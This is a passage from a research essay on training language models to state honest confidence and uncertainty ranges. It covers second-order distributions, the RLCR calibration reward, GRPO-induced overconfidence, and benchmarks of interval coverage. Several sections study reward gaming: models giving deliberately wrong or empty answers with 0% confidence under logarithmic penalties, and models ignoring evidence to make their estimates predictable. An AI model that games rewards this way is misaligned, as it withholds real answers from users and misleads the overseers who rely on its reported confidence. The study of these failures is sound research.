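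The impossibility theorems don't apply to this training, because each adapter learns from an ordinary loss and nothing rewards the range itself. A developer could then train one model to state the range in words. The lowest and highest of the five answers are known numbers, so a squared-error loss on each end would reward the model for reproducing them. The model would then report the spread of the adapters' answers accurately, but what that spread measures would still be an open question.

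Disagreement between models reflects differences in their training, so models trained in similar ways can agree on the same mistake. In the rain example, five models that all lack the measurement separating the two kinds of day would each settle on 55% with enough data, and their range would shrink to nothing. Johnson and colleagues found this kind of false agreement when they tested how well models could predict the share of people who would choose each label for an image, using images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people. Eight separately trained networks had an average squared error of 0.053, but the error estimated from their disagreement was only 0.014. On a harder version with scrambled images and extra categories, the actual error rose to 0.148 while the estimate stayed at 0.014.

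Adapters can also agree for reasons other than evidence about the question. When Manchingal and colleagues gave their system harmful requests, the adapters nearly always began with a refusal because of their safety training. For one model, the lowest probability for the preferred answer averaged 0.93 on harmful requests and 0.32 on harmless ones.

Of the methods that start from point predictors, this one is closest in form to what defenders of imprecise beliefs describe. It keeps several exact probability estimates and abstains when they don't settle the matter. But it includes only the estimates from the five adapters the developer trained, rather than every estimate the evidence allows. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five adapters are too few to represent all the plausible ones. They also prove that adding an adapter can only widen the ranges, so the width depends partly on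 how many adapters the developer can train.

### Asking for a distribution over probabilities

A model could instead spread weight over several probabilities, for example by giving half its weight to a 40% chance of rain and half to a 70% chance. Statisticians call this a second-order distribution. Several methods train neural networks to produce one directly, usually by minimizing an ordinary loss averaged over the reported distribution.

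With the Brier score, the half-and-half report loses 0.225 if it rains (the average of 0.36 and 0.09) and 0.325 if it stays dry. Putting all the weight on 55% loses 0.2025 and 0.3025. The concentrated report is better in both cases by 0.0225, the variance of the half-and-half distribution. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that this happens with all the common losses of this type. A model given 6 heads in 10 tosses does best by reporting certainty that the chance of heads is 60%, just as it would after 60,000 heads in 100,000 tosses.

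Designers of these methods noticed the problem and added a penalty for concentrating the distribution. Bengs and colleagues simulated the result for a fair coin, dividing the possible probabilities into 1,000 equal bins. They reported the spread as entropy. The table gives the number of bins that an evenly spread distribution with the same entropy would fill.

| Weight on the penalty | After 10 tosses | After 1,000 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
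|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 167 | 29 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 595 | 63 | 7 |
| 1 | 784 | 86 | 9 |
| 10 | 995 | 292 | 29 |

The spread shrinks with more data in most rows, as it should, but the weight the developer chooses determines how uncertain the model appears after a given number of tosses. No single weight is right for every coin. For a fair coin, a weight of 0.5 happens to give about the same spread as standard Bayesian updating from a uniform starting belief. For a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, the same weight again gives about 7 bins after 100,000 simulated tosses, while Bayesian updating would give about 3.

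In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) prove that two broad classes of loss are not even proper, meaning that a dishonest report can have a lower expected loss than an honest one. They calculate expected loss by averaging twice, first over the outcomes that each probability predicts and then over the forecaster's second-order belief. The first class consists of almost continuous losses that rank reports by the average probability they gave to the actual outcome. The second includes many losses with a penalty for concentration. They note that the two classes don't cover every possible loss.

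Strict propriety fails for every loss, though, by the same reasoning as in the rain example. If a belief's average probability of rain is m, the expected loss of any report is m times its loss if it rains plus (1 − m) times its loss if it stays dry. The beliefs "certainly 55%" and "half on 40%, half on 70%" have the same m, so the same reports are best for both. To learn the difference from a loss, a model would need a sample of true probabilities, but the data contain only outcomes. Bengs and colleagues conclude that a model can learn this kind of uncertainty only by starting with a belief (a prior) and updating it on evidence, and the prior then affects the width.

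Even a perfectly honest second-order distribution would not be an imprecise belief. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes the imprecise view as allowing someone to say there is no answer to whether one outcome is more likely than another. A distribution over probabilities always gives an answer, because it has an average. A farmer who puts half the weight on 40% and half on 70% expects to lose 5.5 by leaving the hay out and 6.5 by covering it, so leaves it out. The farmer who believed "40% to 70%" could not rank those options without a further rule.

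### Scoring two outcomes instead of one

A single flip can't distinguish a fair coin from one that is equally likely to have a 25% or a 75% chance of heads, but a second flip of the same coin can help.

| Result | Fair coin | Coin with a 25% or 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on both of two tosses | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Tails on both | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.375 |

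0.3125 is the average of 0.25² and 0.75². Pairs of tosses are observable, so under a strictly proper score on the predicted pair, a model does best by giving different reports for the two coins. The incentive is small, because under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), a model that wrongly treats the second coin as fair has an average loss of 1.386 per pair, compared with 1.355 for an honest model.

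Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. Their model predicts one answer to a question, then sees a real answer and predicts a second, independent one. They compare this to a student peeking at a neighbour's work, which helps only a student who doesn't already know the answer. Seeing a head leaves the chance of another at 50% for the fair coin, but raises it to 62.5% for the other coin. Multiplying the original probability by the increase gives 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625, which is the variance of the other coin's true chance of heads. The square root is 0.25, so the model can report a chance of 50%, give or take 25 percentage points.

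They prove that any model's calibrated predictions of pairs contain the average and the variance of the true probability across the cases the model cannot tell apart. In the test with labelled images, the best model trained on pairs implied a squared error of 0.054, and the true error was 0.052. On the harder version, the implied error was 0.153 and the true error was 0.150.

The method also helps when a question has many acceptable answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on statements about the digits of π, such as the digit's name or whether it is even. A true statement can have a low probability because there are many other true things the model could write. For each statement the model wrote, they measured the probability it assigned to that statement, then measured it again as if an expert had just made the same statement. A large rise suggested that the model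 had not learned the digit. Filtering out statements with large rises left about the same share of false statements as other common filters did, or a smaller one.

A pair of outcomes per day gives the variance of the chances, but the variance doesn't determine their range. If half the rainy days have a 40% chance and half have a 70% chance, the average is 55% and the standard deviation is 15 points, so one standard deviation on each side gives "40% to 70%". But a group in which one day in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have a 60% chance has the same average and standard deviation. Telling these groups apart requires three or more outcomes per day. Johnson and colleagues derive guaranteed ranges from the variance alone, but these ranges are wide. For the rainy days, a range guaranteed to contain the true chance at least 90% of the time runs from about 8% to 100%.

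A larger difficulty is that many questions have only one outcome. Tomorrow's weather, for example, happens only once. Questions of fact raise a different problem, because two experts who know the capital of a country will give the same answer, so the second adds no information. The true probability of each answer is then 0 or 1, and a model that is 55% sure of an answer has a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 for that probability, whatever evidence it has.

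When many people answer the same question, the probability of each answer is nearly observable. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier use items labelled by many people to train a model to predict the share choosing each label, then measure its errors on items left out of training. For example, if the prediction was within 15 percentage points of the true share on 80% of those items, a prediction of 55% becomes "40% to 70%". Ranges built this way contain the true share for about 80% of new items of the same kind. In tests on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the ranges contained the true shares at least as often as the target, on average.

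The interval score could also reward a range for the share of people who would choose a label, because that share is a quantity. The difficulty with ranges of probabilities doesn't arise here because the data contain the probabilities. This gives useful ranges for opinions and repeated events, but not for the one-off questions that defenders of imprecise beliefs often have in mind.

### Scoring a forecast of the model's later estimate

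A one-off question can still have a second observable number, the probability a forecaster gives after seeing more evidence. A model might say "55% now, and after an hour of research my estimate will probably be between 40% and 70%". The later estimate is unknown now but will be observed, so the interval score applies to that range.

This separates the two coins. After one toss, the estimate for the fair coin stays at 50%, while the estimate for the other coin moves to 37.5% or 62.5%. After hundreds of tosses it will be close to 25% or 75%, so the honest 90% interval for that later estimate is about "25% to 75%". This also allows a consistency check, because the average of the estimates a model expects to give later must equal its estimate now.

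The danger is that the model can make its later estimate easy to predict by ignoring the evidence. Suppose the reward combines the Brier score of the later estimate with w times the interval score of the earlier forecast. If the later estimates are a distance d above or below 50%, the average loss for the second coin is

0.1875 + (0.25 − d)² + 2wd.

This is smallest at d = 0.25 − w. With w = 0.1, the model does best by first forecasting "35% to 65%", then saying 35% after evidence that supports 25%, or 65% after evidence that supports 75%. With w at 0.25 or above, it does best by never changing its estimate. A developer can remove this incentive by taking the later estimate from a separate model, or by letting the interval score affect only the earlier forecast.

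The economics paper *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) shows that payments based on predictions can distinguish experts from impostors when expertise means acquiring information and refining beliefs. The paper aims to identify experts, but its result supports the idea that a payment can usefully depend on how beliefs change as well as on the initial beliefs.

A range for a later estimate shows how much the model's current estimate could change with more evidence, so it depends on which evidence the developer specifies. An hour of research may settle the population of a town but barely affect a forecast of next year's election. A narrow range can therefore mean either that the model already knows a lot or that the research would not help.

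This would satisfy people who prefer single probabilities, since they already explain the difference between the tested and the unseen coin by how easily the estimate moves. It wouldn't satisfy defenders of imprecise beliefs, because to forecast a later estimate honestly under the interval score, the model needs a single distribution over what it might learn, and a forecaster with an imprecise belief doesn't have one. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, addresses such forecasters. A model trained for average reward behaves like a forecaster with one distribution, so using the paper's methods would require a different kind of training.

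## Can training make a model's stated confidence honest?

Training for average reward leads a model towards a single probability for each event, which is what most developers ask for when they want a model to express uncertainty. The model writes an answer followed by its stated confidence, the probability it gives that the answer is right, as in "Canberra, 95%". The answer is either right or wrong, and someone can check which, so a strictly proper score can reward the model for reporting that probability honestly.

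### Confidence before any special training

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 59% right. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but one of the models were underconfident.

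One set, called LifeEval, varies the difficulty without changing the type of question. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true chance. For guesses within 1 year, the models stated 34% on average, while the true chance was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81%, while the true chance was 92%. Stated confidence therefore rose little more than half as much as the true chance between the hardest and easiest versions. People show the same pattern, which Michael and colleagues attribute to confidence being a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

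The averages combine models with very different results. On LifeEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average confidence of 53.4% when its true chance of being right was 53.8%, while Claude Haiku 3 stated 79.8% when its true chance was 53.0%. The correlation between stated confidence and true chance averaged 0.94 for models trained to reason at length and 0.48 for the others.

Models also round their stated confidence. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models. Michael and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of the probabilities three of the models assigned internally to their answers were multiples of 5%. The habit probably comes from human writing. A Brier reward would do little to remove it, because rounding to the nearest 5% moves a probability by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most 0.0006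 to the expected Brier score.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The usual reward for training a reasoning model is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to this reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

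C − (q − C)².

A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong answer with 80% confidence earns −0.64. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly states p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − p) × [−p²] = p².

Suppose a model can choose between an answer that is 60% likely to be right and another that is 30% likely. If the model states its confidence honestly, the first has an expected reward of 0.36 and the second 0.09. As with the Brier score itself, misstating the confidence lowers the expected reward by the square of the error, so claiming 90% confidence in the first answer gives 0.27 instead of 0.36. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

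### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated. Under a Brier penalty alone, it loses nothing, while an honest attempt with probability p of being right has an expected loss of p(1 − p). The reward for a right answer must be large enough to make up the difference. If a right answer earned only 0.5 instead of 1, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.06, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0.

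The problem is worse with a logarithmic penalty, which makes the reward 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table compares the expected rewards.

| Chance that the best answer is right | Honest attempt, Brier penalty | Honest attempt, logarithmic penalty | Deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0 |
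| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a model scores higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 5 lowers that threshold to about 2% but does not remove it.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition on the reward for a correct answer. At every stated confidence q, the reward must be at least as large as the penalty when the answer is right minus the penalty when it is wrong. For the Brier penalty, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it grows without limit as q approaches zero, but a developer could cap it at about 4.6 by restricting stated confidence to between 1% and 99%.

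Damani and colleagues tested this on a simple guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions also allowed it to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence if it was really unsure. Under the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. Under the Brier penalty it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.02. (To calculate this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.)

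On ordinary factual questions, though, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty showed no sign of deliberate errors. It reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% with the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues suspect that gaming depends on the data and the model's size. The instructions may matter too, since a model can learn to exploit a behaviour only if it sometimes tries it, and the guessing game's instructions suggested the invalid answer.

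Without the reward for correct answers, a model that had already learned to answer the factual questions began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, which matched its stated confidence, so its calibration error was 0.00, the best possible score. When the penalty adjusted only the text after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62%.

### How well the training works

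In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. They tested the trained models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

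| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model predicting confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers almost always stated 90% to 100% confidence. RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed nearly all the calibration error. On unfamiliar questions it did better than the alternatives, but its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

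A version of RLCR trained on mathematics also had lower calibration error than the model rewarded only for right answers (0.10 versus 0.26 on mathematics, and 0.25 versus 0.49 elsewhere). But here a separate confidence predictor was as well calibrated as RLCR and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this ability, called discrimination, by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.78 for the separate predictor and 0.67 for RLCR, where random guessing would give 0.5.

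In RLCR, the model also writes a short analysis of what could be wrong before it states its confidence. But most of the improvement seems to come from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the confidence figures were consistent with each other. When a question has only one right answer, the model's confidence in the different answers it gives should add up to no more than 100%. The totals for RLCR were close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar questions, where the model sometimes stated high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

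Later studies found different results on how well this training carries over to new subjects. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, trained the newer Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. The model was well calibrated on another mathematics test but had a calibration error of 0.73 on a set of factual questions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, also trained only on mathematics, with a method that makes the model state its confidence before answering. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the error on factual questions fell from 0.66 to 0.14. The studies used different models, methods and questions, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

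Zhang and colleagues propose training the model further on the new subject without using the correct answers. The model answers each question several times, and its target confidence in an answer is the share of attempts that gave that answer. This reduced the error on the factual questions from 0.73 to 0.29. The method trains stated confidence to match the model's behaviour, which is one of the meanings of honesty distinguished earlier. It improves calibration only to the extent that answers the model gives more often are more likely to be correct. The method also rewards the most common answer, so the model can end up giving the same wrong answer on every attempt with nearly 100% confidence. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the targets from earlier rounds of training.

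The confidence levels a model already tends to give can also limit what it learns. Reinforcement learning adjusts the responses a model already produces, so a model that nearly always gives its confidence as 90% or more produces few low figures for the reward to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore proposes training the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples with confidence levels spread across the whole scale.

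### Which scoring rule trains the best forecaster?

When a model forecasts an event fixed in advance, such as whether a named candidate will win an election, it cannot choose an answer that is sure to be wrong. In theory, the logarithmic score is then as safe as the Brier score, and under any strictly proper score the model's expected score is best when it reports its actual probability estimate. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the choice of score still matters in practice.

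They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, giving it only information from before each event was settled. They repeated the training with five strictly proper scores and tested the resulting models on 965 other questions. Two of the scores, from the beta family, vary the weight λ in the general proper-score formula given earlier. One puts more weight on low probabilities and the other on probabilities near 50%.

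| Score used as the reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | −0.559 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | −0.519 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | −0.513 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | −0.527 | 0.735 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.045 | −0.522 | 0.737 |
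| Beta, near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.095 | −0.554 | 0.737 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved on the original model. As a baseline, always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would give a Brier score of 0.204. The model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and discrimination, and the one trained with the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and calibration. The model trained with the beta score that concentrates on probabilities near 50% did worst on three of the four measures. That may be because most of the test events were unlikely, and this score gives little reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% one.

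Those results come from one training run per score. When Turtel and colleagues ran the Brier and logarithmic versions three times each, the logarithmic version had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the two tied on discrimination. These results are too close to show which version is more accurate overall. The versions differed more consistently in a statistical breakdown of their errors. Forecasts from the Brier-trained models contained more information about what would happen, while those from the log-trained models were less biased and varied less at random.

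The theory of proper scores describes the best possible report, but not how a model moves towards it during limited training. The models also used different amounts of computation, because their average response length ranged from about 360 tokens (word fragments) under the spherical score to about 2,700 under the beta score that did worst.

### How a common training step rewards overconfidence

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and GRPO raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This puts all questions on a similar scale, but it can undo the effect of a proper score.

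Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model gives two responses, "70%" and "80%". The table shows how far the score for "80%" is above or below the average of the two scores.

| | If the event happens | If it does not | Average, with a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Brier reward divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Under the plain Brier reward, "80%" scores a little higher than "70%" on most occasions but falls short by three times as much on the rest, so "70%" does better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. Only their frequency then matters, so the algorithm pushes the model towards "80%". It would push the model from "80%" to "90%" in the same way.

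*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the bias remains in larger groups, although the gain and loss do not become exactly equal. Once a model's forecasts cluster above 50%, their scores differ more when the event fails to happen than when it happens. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward. The bias grows as the forecasts become more extreme, which makes them more extreme still.

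Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, using a logarithmic reward. Under standard GRPO, the forecasts went to 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and to 99% for every category above it. The calibration error was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without its division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

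They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on the results of real biology experiments. It had to predict whether disrupting one gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The calibration error was 0.292 when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it did not. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. Models trained with two other common algorithms, neither of which uses this division, were also well calibrated.

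The simple fix is to leave out the division, as both Damani and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues did. Li and colleagues keep it, but they score confidence against the share of the group's answers that were right instead of against a single outcome. That share varies less from one group to the next, so the distortion should be smaller.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence either right after reading a question or after working out an answer. Li and colleagues prefer the first because the confidence is available after about ten tokens, so a system could pass a hard question to a stronger model without first generating a long answer. They apply the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the correctness reward only to the answer, to stop the model from giving worse answers in order to improve its stated confidence.

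*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that the confidence a model states before reasoning and the confidence it states afterwards estimate different things and need different targets. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves questions like this one. Afterwards, it can judge the answer it has reached. If it solves a question in 6 out of 10 attempts, the target for the early figure is 60% on every attempt, while the target for the later one is 100% on the 6 successes and 0% on the 4 failures.

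Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics. They compared the later confidence figure with several other methods under the same conditions. The table shows the calibration error for their method and for RLCR.

| Questions | RLCR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | RLCR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
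| Trivia | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| Obscure facts | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Accuracy on mathematics was within a percentage point of RLCR's for both models. The gain there was small for the larger model, and RLCR had a slightly better Brier score (0.110 against 0.115). Finlay and colleagues also used the mathematics test questions to choose which version of each trained model to report, which probably inflates every method's results in that row, so the other rows are stronger evidence. When the researchers swapped the two targets, calibration got worse on all three other subjects for both models. On the obscure facts, though, the models were right only about 5% of the time, and no method brought their confidence close to that.

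The comparison also shows why a low calibration error is not enough. One alternative was a simplified version of Li and colleagues' method, without separate rewards for different tokens. With the larger model, it had a calibration error of only 0.023 on mathematics, but its discrimination was 0.508, barely better than chance. The model stated nearly the same confidence for every question, like the forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day.

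The change from the first confidence figure to the second gives some of the information that a forecast of the model's later estimate would. On unfamiliar subjects, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 when it was wrong. These shifts are small, and they come from the model's own reasoning, without new evidence about the question.

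### Several answers, each with a probability

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence for each. For an uncertain diagnosis, these might be tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty across the three.

On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can count as right, the lists contained 0.77 right diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when the researchers drew three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first answer on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The stated chance that at least one diagnosis was right was well calibrated, with an error of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give lists without the confidence penalty.

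The method did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The right answer was among the model's three answers less than 30% of the time, so an honest model's confidence in them should usually have added up to well under 100%, but the figures tended to add up to 100%. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit the model had before the training and kept because it did not explore enough alternatives. Lower figures would have earned a higher reward if the model had tried them.

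A list like this shows which alternatives the model has considered, but it gives each one a single probability rather than a range. "Tuberculosis 40%" could be a frequency observed in thousands of similar patients or a guess based on very little information.

### Ignorance or known chance

The same problem affects every form of stated confidence. A model can honestly answer "heads, 50%" for both the tested coin and the unseen one, and RLCR gives it an expected reward of 0.25 in both cases. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to chance.

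Their experiments contain both kinds of uncertainty. A model might be 30% sure of an answer on HotpotQA because the paragraph that settles the question is missing. It might also be 30% sure of its guess about the next draw because, even after thousands of draws, the most common option comes up only 30% of the time. Looking for missing information would help only in the first case, but a user can't tell from an honest "30%" which case applies.

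## Do language models' ranges for quantities hold the truth as often as they claim?

For an unknown quantity, a model can give a range instead of a single number with a stated confidence. Language models' ranges usually contain the true value less often than the models claim, and this is still true of the newest models.

### Intervals from the newest models

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each task has an invented story, such as one about farmers deciding whether to irrigate, and most include data. The model writes and runs code to answer a question about cause and effect, such as how much irrigation adds to soil erosion. The researchers generated the data from equations, so they know the true effect. Some tasks ask for a 95% interval around the estimate.

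The models' 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both an ordinary exam and a harder one. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra did best on the harder exam's right-or-wrong questions but came fourth overall because its intervals were weaker than its estimates.

In one task, the estimate depended heavily on the statistical method, and models chose different methods on different attempts. The true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three attempts. Its interval scored well on the first attempt and very badly on the other two. A standard formula for an interval assumes the chosen method is correct, so the interval's width doesn't include uncertainty about the method.

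### Forecasts and facts

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested forecasting rather than data analysis, with 1,000 questions such as how large the silver shortage would be in 2025. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search a collection of about 320,000 news articles.

None of the 11 models gave 90% intervals that contained the true answer at least 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1% coverage, GPT-5.4 had 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. The widths were still somewhat informative, since models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000.

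Many of the misses must have been large. Qin and Andriushchenko applied the interval score to logarithms, and GPT-5.4 had an average loss of 7.32. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-5.4 would have scored about the same by always giving intervals whose upper end was 1,500 times the lower end, as long as every interval contained the truth.

The wording of the request also affects the results. When the prompt did not name a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68% and its average loss rose to 11.44. That coverage is not overconfident, because the model had not claimed any particular level. More reasoning helped some models, raising Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

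The shortfall was far larger when Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With more reasoning, the models gave wider intervals, but these did not contain the true figure significantly more often.

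Some of this may come from the wording of the question. The sample prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which for a survey percentage usually means the margin of error from questioning a limited number of people. With 1,000 respondents and a true share of 20%, that margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way. A model that interpreted the request this way would give a narrow interval that reflected sampling error rather than its confidence in the answer. Many of the estimates were also wrong. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%.

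### When a higher confidence level changes almost nothing

A model that uses confidence levels correctly should give much wider intervals at 99% than at 90%. Epstein and colleagues tested this with FermiEval, the set of powers-of-ten questions mentioned earlier. The questions come from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One example is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The researchers used 500 questions to adjust their methods and another 500 for testing.

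The study tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap even when it appeared in 2025, along with three open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was to give two whole-number powers of ten as the ends of a 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% interval. It could give the same power twice if it put enough probability on that value.

The 65% coverage given earlier for 99% intervals is an average over the three main models. Coverage stayed roughly the same whichever confidence level the prompt specified. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o-mini, and its last column shows the predictions of a hypothesis proposed by Epstein and colleagues.

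| Level requested | Coverage | Prediction if the model uses 65% of its distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 58.5% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

According to the hypothesis, a model has a full distribution over possible answers but uses only a slice of it on each attempt. The slice's position varies at random, but it always holds the same share of the probability. The model gives correct quantiles for the slice, as if it were the whole distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval for the slice contains 0.9 × 65% = 58.5% of the full distribution. A 99.8% interval contains just under 65%, so asking for more confidence cannot raise coverage above 65%.

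The hypothesis also suggests a remedy. The developer asks the same question many times at the 90% level, then takes the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. With a 65% slice, the lower ends are spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% points of the full distribution. Their 5% quantile is therefore at the 3.25% + 0.05 × 35% = 5% point, where the lower end of a 90% range should be. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any slice size, but they did not test it on a model.

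A simpler explanation is that models copy interval widths from human writing and barely adjust them to the level requested in the prompt. Both explanations predict flat coverage. Repeating a question could distinguish them, because a moving slice would shift the interval each time, while a copied width would not necessarily do so. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models do widen their intervals as the requested level rises from 80% to 95%, but by too little.

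If the slice hypothesis is right, it is unclear whether the narrow intervals are dishonest, because each one correctly describes the distribution the model used on that attempt. Epstein and colleagues argue for instead defining the model's belief as the average over all attempts. Otherwise, any narrow interval could be defended on the grounds that the model's belief was narrow at that moment.

### Widening the intervals afterwards

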